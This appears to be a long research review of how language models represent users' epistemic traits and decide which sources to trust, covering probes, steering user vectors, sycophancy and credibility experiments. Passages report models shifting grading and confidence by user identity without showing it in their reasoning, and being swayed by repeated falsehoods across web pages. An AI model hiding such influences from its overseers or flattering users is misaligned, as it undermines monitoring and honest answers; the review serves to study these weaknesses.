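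The revealed beliefs were hard to establish, however. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, it nearly always made the main character a woman, whatever the conversation contained. They found questions without a heavy bias only for gender, and only for the smaller of their two models. Researchers will probably find it even harder to establish what a model has inferred about a real person's standards of evidence.

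The decoder experiments also confirm that a decoder can read a user's attributes accurately without being effective for editing them. A decoder that received activations from one middle layer read attributes about as well as one that received them from every layer. But when Choi and colleagues used each decoder to guide edits, only the one that received every layer reliably changed Llama's answers. As a further check, they strengthened a small set of neurons (individual units within the model) linked to France. As Llama increasingly treated the user as French, the decoder's output changed too, although its training had included no such edits.

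A follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), makes the decoder's evidence easier to inspect. It compresses the activations at each token into 16 active concepts, each with an English description, and gives the decoder only those. The new decoder was about as accurate as the earlier one on age and gender. The concepts can be crude. In one example, a user described as male asks about hormonal imbalances, and the relevant concepts include the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Anthropic's researchers report in Transformer Circuits Thread that their tool for turning activations into free text can extract a user's gender from Claude models.

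### Belief Self-Distillation

Age and gender say little about how someone judges evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, come closer. Their method, published in September 2026, covers 13 attributes, and four of them concern the user's epistemology:

- Evidence preference: anecdotal, intuitive, empirical or theoretical.
- Truth-seeking intent: whether the user is after the truth, confirmation or persuasion.
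- Reasoning complexity: simple, moderate or sophisticated.
- Trust in AI: sceptical or trusting.

In these terms, a model should classify Ingrid as empirical and Marcus as anecdotal, based on their messages about zinc.

The method begins by asking the model about the user. Given a conversation with Marcus, the model gets a multiple-choice question about the kind of evidence he prefers. Holmov and colleagues record the probability of each answer letter, repeat the question with other wordings and with the options in a different order, and average the results. Suppose the model gives 55 per cent to anecdotal, 20 to intuitive, 15 to empirical and 10 to theoretical. Those four numbers become the training target. (Holmov and colleagues call them the model's belief about the user, in the sense that they help to predict its behaviour. Whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense is a philosophical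 question.)

The next step compresses the conversation. The model reads it, and a table of learned weights, A, turns the 4,096 activations at the last token of one layer into a list of only 128 numbers, which is the user vector:

v = Ah

A second copy of the model then gets the multiple-choice question without the conversation. On its own it could only guess. A second table of weights, B, turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers, which are added to this copy's activations:

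h′ = h + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers are as close as possible to the target. If b is the target probability of each option and q is the second copy's probability, the quantity to minimise is:

D = Σ b × log(b / q)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Neither copy of the model changes during training. Since the second copy is never given Marcus's messages, everything it gets right about him must come from the 128 numbers.

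Once the method is trained, Holmov and colleagues train a separate probe for each attribute to read it from the user vectors. They also use the vectors to try to change how the model represents the user. To do this, they take the average vector of users whom the model classifies as, for instance, empirical and subtract the average vector of those it classifies as anecdotal. They add the difference, which points from anecdotal to empirical, to the model's activations through B and ask the multiple-choice question again.

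The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on real chats and adversarial prompts. Probes worked nearly as well on the user vector as on the full activations, recovering the model's top answer 75 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 79 to 80 per cent, averaged over the 13 attributes. In Llama, edits through the user vector changed the model's answer to the intended one in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for edits to the full activations and 13 per cent for random edits of the same size. The user vector's advantage was smaller in the other two models. In Qwen, the figures were 51, 38 and 27 per cent.

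Trust in AI was among the easiest attributes to edit, with success rates between 86 and 100 per cent in all three models. For reasoning complexity, the rate was 100 per cent in Llama, 55 in Qwen and 60 in OLMo. Both attributes belong to a group of eight that also includes evidence preference and truth-seeking intent. The group's average success rate was 83 per cent in Llama, 68 in Qwen and 67 in OLMo. But the edits were not very selective. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed the answers about the other twelve 37 per cent of the time on average, so an edit meant to make Marcus look more empirical could easily also make him look better educated.

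### Why a faithful reading can be wrong

Holmov and colleagues always score user vectors against the model's own answer about the user. If Llama classifies Marcus as someone who prefers empirical evidence, a vector that predicts "empirical" is scored as correct, whether or not the classification is right. They are open about this, and it is the right target for finding out what the model has inferred, but it means that none of their scores measure how well the models understand people.

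Agreement between models doesn't show that their picture of the user is accurate either, because models trained on much the same text could share the same stereotypes. The three models arranged their users in similar ways, and Holmov and colleagues found that they could rotate one model's user vectors to fit another's. When they moved a vector across in this way, the second model adopted the first model's judgement in 53 to 54 per cent of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation.

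The model also has to guess, because none of the 13 attributes has "unknown" as a value, though many conversations contain no clue to what the user would accept as evidence. A model could express its uncertainty by spreading its probabilities evenly, but the probes are trained only on its top answer, which discards this information. The answers also depend on wording and order. On average, only 72 to 78 per cent of the reworded and reordered versions of a question agreed with the majority answer. A single label for the whole conversation also can't represent Ingrid, whose standards vary with the subject.

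Holmov and colleagues measured most of their edits by repeating the multiple-choice questions. They give examples of edits that changed a film recommendation or a story's hero, but they did not measure whether a model that classifies a user as anecdotal then offers more anecdotes. This gap matters more for a chatbot than the previous one, because the model might represent Marcus's preference and still answer him as it answers Ingrid.

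### Stated attributes and natural conversations

Many studies of user models state the user's attribute in the prompt, which makes the right answer easy to know. Holmov and colleagues tested this practice by writing four sentences for each value of each attribute and placing them before ordinary requests. In one prompt, the user says hello, admits to distrusting what AI says, and asks for three ways to save energy. The researchers trained one set of probes on these prompts and another on natural conversations, then tested both on both kinds of text. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and give rare and common values equal weight. Guessing would score about 0.34.

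| | Trained on stated attributes, tested on the same | Trained on stated attributes, tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations, tested on stated attributes | Trained on natural conversations, tested on the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Probes that are almost perfect on stated attributes do little better than chance on natural conversations. Part of the reason is that the first test is very easy. Holmov and colleagues held back some of the requests for testing but used the same four sentences per value throughout, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising a sentence from training. The tests also define the right answer differently, as what the user said in the first and what the model inferred in the second. The fall from 0.99 to 0.43 therefore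 exaggerates how differently models represent the two kinds of user, but it is still a good reason to distrust probes trained and tested only on invented users, including the probes behind the dashboard.

Stating an attribute may also have little effect on the model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users give a wrong answer to an exam question and describe themselves as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. For any given model, the claimed level changed how often it agreed with the wrong answer by at most 4.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for intermediates and experts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

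Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't encode expertise at all goes too far, because two groups can have very similar averages and still differ in a small, consistent way that a probe would detect. The behavioural result is more solid and suggests that these models, which had around seven billion parameters, made little use of whatever they encoded about expertise.

### The default user and the sceptical user

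Most of a user vector is the same for everyone. In Holmov and colleagues' study, the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with their average, and only about a fifth of their content was specific to a user. The probes' predictions for the average vector describe a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, no strong emotions and good intentions, but only the prediction of good intentions had high confidence (0.98).

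Holmov and colleagues call this the default user and suggest that it reflects the conversations they used. That seems right, so this average over one collection of chats is not necessarily what a model assumes about a stranger. Even so, if Marcus has written only a line or two, a model's picture of him probably depends more on what it has inferred about other people than on anything about him.

A more troubling result is that the direction from scepticism of AI to trust in it was nearly the same as the direction from adversarial to benign intent. The directions from hostile to conversational style and from low to high tolerance of AI errors were also close to these two, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Changing the inferred intent also changed how often Llama refused the same harmful requests.

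Users who distrust a chatbot are often applying a sensible standard of evidence. Ingrid may ask for the name of a trial because she knows that chatbots sometimes invent references. If a model represents her caution in nearly the same way as malice, it may become guarded with the users who check its claims. Holmov and colleagues did not test whether this happens, because their refusal experiments edited the model's representation of the user's intent, not of the user's scepticism.

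The sceptical and adversarial directions may also look alike because more than half of the conversations came from the collection of adversarial prompts. Each direction is a difference between two averages, so if a model classifies most of those prompts as both adversarial and sceptical, both directions will mainly point from adversarial prompts to ordinary chats. They would then look alike even if the model could easily tell a careful reader from an attacker. Recalculating the sceptical direction from ordinary chats alone would show which explanation is right.

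### Keeping track of a user over a conversation

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) describes a small experiment with Qwen3-8B on 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad. Another model wrote conversations in which a user implies that a claim is true, implies that it is false, or seems unsure. Each conversation then moves to another topic for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question.

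At that point, a probe still correctly identified which of the three views the user had expressed 82 per cent of the time. A simple classifier using only the words was right 58 per cent of the time. A separate probe correctly classified the claim as true or false 78 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contained information about both the user's belief and the fact, which fits the finding that many errors on belief confirmation come from answering the wrong question.

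The experiment then blocked the model's attention from the final token to the user's first message. The probe's accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38 and 40 per cent, close to chance, while its accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80 per cent. This suggests that Qwen retrieves information from the user's earlier message when needed, instead of maintaining a record of what the user thinks. The block was broad, so the result doesn't rule out a record in a form the probe couldn't read.

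Editing the activations failed to change the user's apparent belief. The direction from "believes it is false" to "believes it is true" differed from one claim to the next, with cosine similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. This model, at least, seems to have no general direction for "the user believes this" that an experimenter could edit. That makes it less likely that a user's reasons can be read in the same way, because reasons vary more than true-or-false judgments do.

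Models can also revise their picture of the user quickly. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a child talked to Llama-3.2-3B about dinosaurs, and then a parent took over the keyboard. If the new user announced the change, the reading from a probe for age switched almost at once. Otherwise it took up to about two turns, depending on the new user's age group. When the experimenter asked the model for the user's age group, it usually answered "child", whoever was typing. For a model this small, asking was a much worse guide than the probe. Belief Self-Distillation takes its targets from answers to such questions, although its models are larger and their answers less skewed toward one option.

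### What people want from an answer

Researchers have to compare a model's picture of the user with people to check its accuracy. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for what users want in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to score messages from 0 to 1 on assumptions such as "the user is right", "the user is seeking validation" and "the user is seeking objectivity". Many of the messages asked for personal advice, including posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the models often assumed that these users wanted validation.

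Cheng, Sieh and colleagues then asked two groups of people about some of the same questions. One group said what kind of support the person asking wanted. The other imagined putting the question to an AI system and said what kind of support they would expect. For the forum posts, 68 per cent of the first group's answers were reassurance or emotional support, compared with 54 per cent of the second group's. For questions written to hint at a wish for reassurance, the figures were 94 and 58 per cent. The models' scores were closer to the first group's answers. The researchers conclude that models learn from conversations between people and don't account for people wanting more objective answers from a machine.

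This is plausible, but the two groups answered different questions. People's expectations of an AI system depend partly on what they think it can do, and someone who expects only information from a chatbot might still have liked some comfort. The participants also hadn't written the messages themselves. The study shows a mismatch with what people expect of AI, but it doesn't show that the models misread their actual users.

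Cheng, Sieh and colleagues also trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, then used the probes to edit the activations. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants emotional support made the answers more validating, as expected. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made the answers vaguer and more hedged, which nobody had predicted. Perhaps the models associate objectivity with not taking sides. Editing along a direction labelled "prefers empirical evidence" could also have unexpected effects, which researchers could discover only by testing the resulting answers.

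### Unspoken awareness of who is asking

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce reported in *user awareness in frontier models* that a reasoning model's picture of the user often doesn't appear in its chain of thought. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives the model a logged-in user's email address, so they could supply 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public. In tasks unrelated to the user, Claude had to say how confident it was that it would act in a dilemma as it had said it would, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, or grade an answer from 1 to 10.

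When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower about its own behaviour and 1.5 points lower about solving the problems. It also gave the same answers slightly lower grades. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. In a comparison of 24 models from several developers, 22 were less confident about their own behaviour when told that the user was Askell than with ordinary users, but the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

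The user's identity appeared in Claude's written reasoning in under 1 per cent of trials. In the comparison of 24 models, some older ones mentioned it often (64 per cent of the time for GLM-4.6 and 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5), while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63 per cent, was an exception among recent models. Searching most current models' reasoning for signs of a user model will therefore miss influences that are clear in their answers.

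Zhong and colleagues don't know why the shifts occur. Their results make a model's own standards harder to measure, because its stated confidence and how strictly it grades answers can depend on an email address. A direct prompt leaves out the persona, but the model may still have some representation of a user.

Telling Claude to grade objectively reduced the difference in its grading between users but didn't eliminate it. Zhong and colleagues also tried four detailed marking schemes, and all except the longest eliminated the difference.

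## Experiments on which sources models trust

People can't check most of what they believe, so their epistemology depends largely on whom they choose to believe. Guan points out that hardly anyone has confirmed first-hand that germs cause fevers. People accept it because doctors and teachers say so. A language model has likewise learned nearly everything from text that people wrote, and it has to choose between sources again whenever it searches the web for a user. Most experiments on which sources models trust use direct prompts, so they measure the models' own standards rather than their predictions about people.

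In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the abilities that protect people from being misinformed by others. A vigilant listener considers whether the speaker knows what she is talking about and whether she would gain by misleading the listener. This vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to walk into them but keep half an eye on where everyone is going.

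Psychologists disagree about how vigilant people are about what they are told. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted while that word appeared tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them at first and needed some effort to stop. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Other researchers repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic belief. Some tests of language models are open to a similar objection, because they use invented facts with nothing at stake.

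### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and asked them to choose between the two answers. The tables first appeared without sources, then with each attributed to a source, which might be a government registry, a local newspaper, a private individual or a social media account like @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer. Since the people and sources were fictional, the models could not have learned the right answer in training.

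The models largely agreed on which sources to trust. They ranked government sources first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An academic title made little difference. This ranking is a sensible enough rule for judging unfamiliar sources, since a registry keeps records and an anonymous account may not. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that it is correct, because governments can be captured by special interests and individuals sometimes know better.

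The ranking is easy to overturn by repeating an answer, because the models respond to repeated text and not to the number of people who vouch for the answer. When two social media users each had a table with the same answer, all the models switched to that answer over the government's, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When one table named both users as its sources, the average shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's answer. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points.

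Almost anyone would consider this a poor standard. Marcus's four friends are better evidence for zinc lozenges than one friend who mentions them four times, as long as the four tried them separately. People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, when a claim seems more accurate to them because they have heard it before. If a model makes this mistake while reading many web pages at once, anyone who can post the same falsehood on several of them can exploit it.

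Telling models to assess each source and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79 per cent, even for source types not included in the training.

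The researchers also asked the models outright which of two sources was more credible. The models usually stated the same preference they showed in the tables, only more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons a model stated the opposite preference. All of these models had to answer with a single letter or number, without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so current frontier models may resist repetition better.

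### Brands and reputations

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on real news outlets, academic publications and online shops. The researchers showed a model two versions of a story with the same meaning, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would have no reason to favour either outlet. Most of the larger models had strong favourites, which tended to be the same across models. The smallest models had weak preferences or none.

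Some of these preferences reflect the source's expertise. Models recommended papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the subject was health, and 19 per cent when it was computer vision. Other preferences are hard to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when it saw the organisation's name, but in only 53 per cent when it saw its handle on X. Models also treated a source differently depending on whether it was described as "established in" a given year or by its equivalent age in years.

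Khan and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. Most models chose the left-leaning and centrist articles more often, and showing the outlets' names strengthened this tendency. When the researchers swapped the names, models chose right-leaning articles much more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so much of the apparent political preference is a preference for particular outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

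If two articles seem equally good to a reader, it is reasonable to prefer the one from the outlet with the better record. The worry is that a model will prefer a source because of its reputation even when the evidence available to it shows that the alternative is better.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that this happens often. They had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers that met a user's requirements. The researchers first worked out which websites each model favoured, by comparing items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. All 12 models favoured Walmart, for instance, but only two favoured Target. Next they looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and the model selected exactly one of them.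 When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. With the sites the other way round, they chose it 2 per cent of the time. (Both figures are medians across models and subjects.)

A site's name clearly has an effect of its own, because every model selected the same items more often when Song and colleagues relabelled them as coming from a favoured site. Models might also have good reasons to prefer a site that the requirements leave out, such as its refund policy. The preference weakened when the researchers supplied information missing from the listings, which suggests that models partly use a site's reputation to fill gaps. Training can also create such a preference, since models learned to favour a source that supplied the better item more often in the training examples.

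### Speakers with something to gain

These experiments mostly concern competence. Motives matter as well, because an expert on zinc who owns a lozenge company may know the truth and not tell it. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes how an ideal listener would take motives into account. The listener assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to a mixture of two rewards:

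R = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone entirely selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. Suppose a stranger recommends a credit card to Marcus and will receive $1,000 if he signs up. The bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so Marcus learns little about the card. If his partner recommends the same card for the same bonus, λ is higher and the recommendation is better evidence. In an experiment with 626 people, the model's predictions for advice on credit cards, houses and medicines correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with people's average judgements.

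Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models the same scenarios. They asked each model how benevolent the speakers were, how attractive the bonuses were and how good the recommended option was. They then used the model's first two answers to calculate how good the ideal listener would think the option was. For four large models without reasoning, such as GPT-4o, the correlation between this prediction and the model's third answer averaged between 0.79 and 0.91. These models' judgements correlated even more closely with people's, at 0.92 to 0.94.

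Reasoning models did worse, with a correlation with the ideal listener of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did well when it received the advice itself (0.79), but showed no sensible pattern when helping a user who had received it (−0.14), which is the more common situation for a chatbot. These are early reasoning models, and their successors may well do better.

Wu and colleagues then moved from invented scenarios to 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated how trustworthy the channel was, how much it gained from the deal and how good the product was. The correlations with the ideal listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation for all twelve combinations of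 model and prompt, but the highest reached only 0.31. The models were also generally more consistent with the ideal listener on short messages than on long ones, which fits the researchers' explanation that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

Even a perfectly vigilant reader would probably show some of this fall. In the credit card scenario, a model judged the same card sixteen times in one conversation, and only the speaker and the bonus changed, so those two things were bound to explain most of the differences between its answers. On YouTube, every speaker had been paid and the products ranged from VPNs to nutritional supplements, so a reader could reasonably base most of a judgement on the message's claims about the product. Wu and colleagues compared the models here only with the ideal listener. People's ratings of the same messages would show how much of the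 fall is a failing. The improvement from one added sentence is better evidence of a failing, because that sentence contained no new information about the channels.

### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model that relies on an unreliable website may have misjudged the site's reliability, or judged it correctly and not used that judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. A model first answers a question with a number, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984. The experimenter then tells the model that a real news site gave a particular answer, and asks the question again. The site's answer is either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites vary in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers scored by combining existing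 ratings.

Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, a site's reliability had almost no effect on how much the models changed their answers. The correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. Percentages and populations are numbers of very different sizes, which could hide an effect. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared answers to the same question with the same error, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51 to 52 per cent of the time. Popularity had about twice as much effect as reliability, but its effect was also small.

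Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but not at distinguishing between sources. GPT-5 was the best at judging claims, but its correlation with source reliability was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o.

To find out why, the researchers asked the models to rate each site's reliability before reconsidering their answers. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real ones, so they were somewhat accurate but wrong about many sites. The size of the models' changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used those ratings only partly. This second problem is probably worse in ordinary use, where models haven't just written their ratings down. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that newer models working as agents could tell good advice from bad when asked, but often followed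 the bad advice anyway.

Models rank a government registry above a social media user but can hardly tell a reliable news site from an unreliable one. That ranking only requires a general idea of what registries and anonymous accounts are like, whereas judging news sites, the only sources in Learn2Discern, requires knowledge of particular publishers. The experiments also differed in that Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two sources on a question they knew nothing about, while Ashkinaze and colleagues set one source against the model's existing answer.

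A user's report of what a website said is also hearsay, so a model might distrust the user rather than the website. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with two models by presenting the claim as something the model had found and verified itself, and got similar results. But hearsay does have an effect in other settings. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was before and after they received one new piece of information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make that less likely. Jhang presented the new information either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that".

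In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models moved 2 to 9 percentage points less in the expected direction when the information was hearsay, as a vigilant listener would. But in several set-ups hearsay also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, whereas a listener who merely discounted the information would still move in the right direction, only less far. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Karakaş and Şimşek on Turkish, which has verb endings that mark how a speaker got the information. People consistently treated these endings as a sign of credibility, while models responded inconsistently and often in the opposite direction.

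### Two forecasters in Harrow

Reputations make it hard to say how much a model should trust a real source. Guan's third study avoids this by giving two invented people a record that the model can see in full. (Guan's first two studies used established roles, such as scientist and spiritual leader.)

In one experiment, the model reads about Oren and Teo, two villagers in Harrow who each answer a yes-or-no question about the river every week, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot. The model sees a log of twenty weeks, in which one of them was right 18 times and the other 10 times. It then reads about another event in the village and a claim about its cause. For example, a fever comes every summer, and the claim is either that it starts in the goat pens or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. There are eight such events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation.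 Depending on the prompt, the claim comes from the better forecaster, the worse forecaster, or nobody. The model gives its credence in the claim from 0 to 100, and it may reason briefly first.

The table shows how much more credence the model gave a claim when the better forecaster made it than when the worse one did. For the last two columns, Guan told the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knows the river, the mill and the orchard have spirits.

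| | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as a villager | Spiritual causes, as a villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
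| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts about the river. Five also used it to judge claims about natural causes, such as goat pens and bad seed, but hardly used it for claims about spirits. The sixth, Llama, used it only for the river forecasts.

The results in the spiritual column could be a floor effect. Without an endorsement, the models' credence in the spiritual claims averaged between 0 and 7, and someone who is nearly certain that there are no spirits will not change their mind because a good judge of river levels says otherwise. The villager prompt tests for this by raising those starting credences to between 26 and 63. With that prompt, Qwen used the record as much for spirits as for natural causes, so a floor effect probably explains its earlier result. A large difference between natural and spiritual causes remained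 in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and a smaller one in DeepSeek.

Guan also varied how the forecasters explained their success. In some prompts the better forecaster said that he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in others that a river spirit showed him what would happen. The log was the same in both cases. When he credited the spirit, his advantage on natural causes fell in every model, by 5 points (Haiku) to 18 points (DeepSeek). His advantage on spiritual causes also fell, except in Qwen, where it rose by 1 point.

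Penalising the forecaster for saying a spirit tells him the river level can be reasonable even though his record hasn't changed. If spirits don't exist, he is wrong about why his forecasts succeed, which is a reason to doubt his explanations of other things. Some models may just have distrusted any method that nobody can check. Haiku and Qwen penalised him at least as much when he credited an intuitive sense of the river as when he credited a spirit. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised him less for crediting intuition.

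A few results from a smaller follow-up are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's credence in claims such as "God answers prayer" was on average 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them than when the worse one did. GPT-5's credence changed by 10.7 points, and that of four other models hardly changed. The follow-up collected only one response per prompt.

### How far Haiku's trust should have moved

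Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of what the villager results would be if the forecasters' records counted fully on every subject. The calculation below is not in Guan's paper. It uses Haiku's average credences in claims nobody had endorsed, which were 38.9 for natural causes and 29.3 for spiritual ones.

The better forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time. If he is equally reliable about true and false claims, he endorses a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1. The worse forecaster is right half the time. His ratio is 1 to 1, and his endorsement should change nothing. For natural causes the calculation is:

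prior odds = 38.9 / 61.1 = 0.64

odds after the better forecaster's endorsement = 0.64 × 9 = 5.73

credence = 5.73 / 6.73 = 85.1 per cent

The same steps for spiritual causes start from odds of 0.41 and end at a credence of 78.9 per cent.

| Claude Haiku 4.5, as a villager | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Credence when nobody endorses the claim | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| Bayes' rule, better forecaster endorses it | 85.1 | 78.9 |
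| Bayes' rule, worse forecaster endorses it | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| Gap that Bayes' rule predicts | 46.2 | 49.6 |
| Gap that Guan observed | 25.0 | 4.6 |

So with full transfer, the two endorsements would differ by about 46 points on natural causes and 50 on spiritual ones. Haiku's gap was a little over half the predicted size for natural causes and less than a tenth for spiritual ones.

The predicted gaps depend on several assumptions. One is that twenty weeks are enough to establish how good the forecasters are. A common correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, lowers the predictions to 41 and 43 points. Another assumption is that each claim is a yes-or-no question, like the forecasts. But a fever could have many causes, and a forecaster who picked the right one out of ten half the time would be well worth listening to. If there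 were ten possible causes and a mistaken forecaster were equally likely to name any of the wrong ones, the predicted gaps would be only 13 and 18 points, and Haiku's 25-point gap for natural causes would be too large.

We therefore can't safely conclude that Haiku gives the record too little weight on natural causes. The comparison between natural and spiritual causes is more reliable. Under all three sets of assumptions, the gap should be larger for spiritual causes than for natural ones, but in Haiku it was less than a fifth as large. The low starting credence can't explain this, because 29.3 leaves plenty of room to rise. However, Haiku, as a villager, lowered its credence in spiritual claims whichever forecaster made them, so the calculation is wrong to treat the worse forecaster's endorsement as neutral.

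Haiku's response is not unreasonable, because full transfer is a doubtful standard. Eighteen good forecasts show that a man knows the river, and they may also show that he is observant, which would help him notice what the goats are doing. They are weak evidence that he knows what the dead want, especially since Harrow has no log to check such claims against. If his record has no bearing on spirits, both endorsements deserve the same weight and the gap should be zero. Haiku's gap of 4.6 points is close to that. Guan notes that children also expect specialists' knowledge to be limited to their subject.

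Sonnet's answers give this reading some support. Answering as a villager, it gave the better forecaster an advantage of 3.0 points on spiritual causes when he said he read the marked post, and 14.4 points when he credited the river spirit. In a village where the spirits are real, a man who gets his forecasts from one of them plausibly knows something about the others. Haiku, GPT-5 and DeepSeek showed no such increase, although it would have been just as reasonable for them.

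The villager prompt also changes two things at once, since spirits exist in it and the model plays someone who has always believed in them. The models may have been playing a villager instead of working out what the record shows. Every model except Sonnet answered each villager prompt only once, so small differences may be noise. Guan proposes giving one person a good record on natural predictions and another a good record on spiritual ones, then having both endorse the same claims. A model that limits trust by relevance should believe each person mainly on the subject they have predicted well.

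## How models change their minds under evidence and pressure

After assessing how far to trust a source, a model still has to determine how much to change its answer. Even without exact numbers, Bayes' rule implies that evidence for a claim should raise the model's credence in it, evidence against the claim should lower that credence, and irrelevant information should leave it unchanged.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o against these demands. The models answered questions on science, general knowledge and mathematics and stated their confidence, sometimes with a passage of text to help them. The table gives the results for the science questions, in per cent.

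| What came with the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| A passage supporting the right answer | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| The same passage, rewritten to conflict with the original | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| The supporting passage plus some conflicting sentences | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
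| The right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| A passage that belongs to another question | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |

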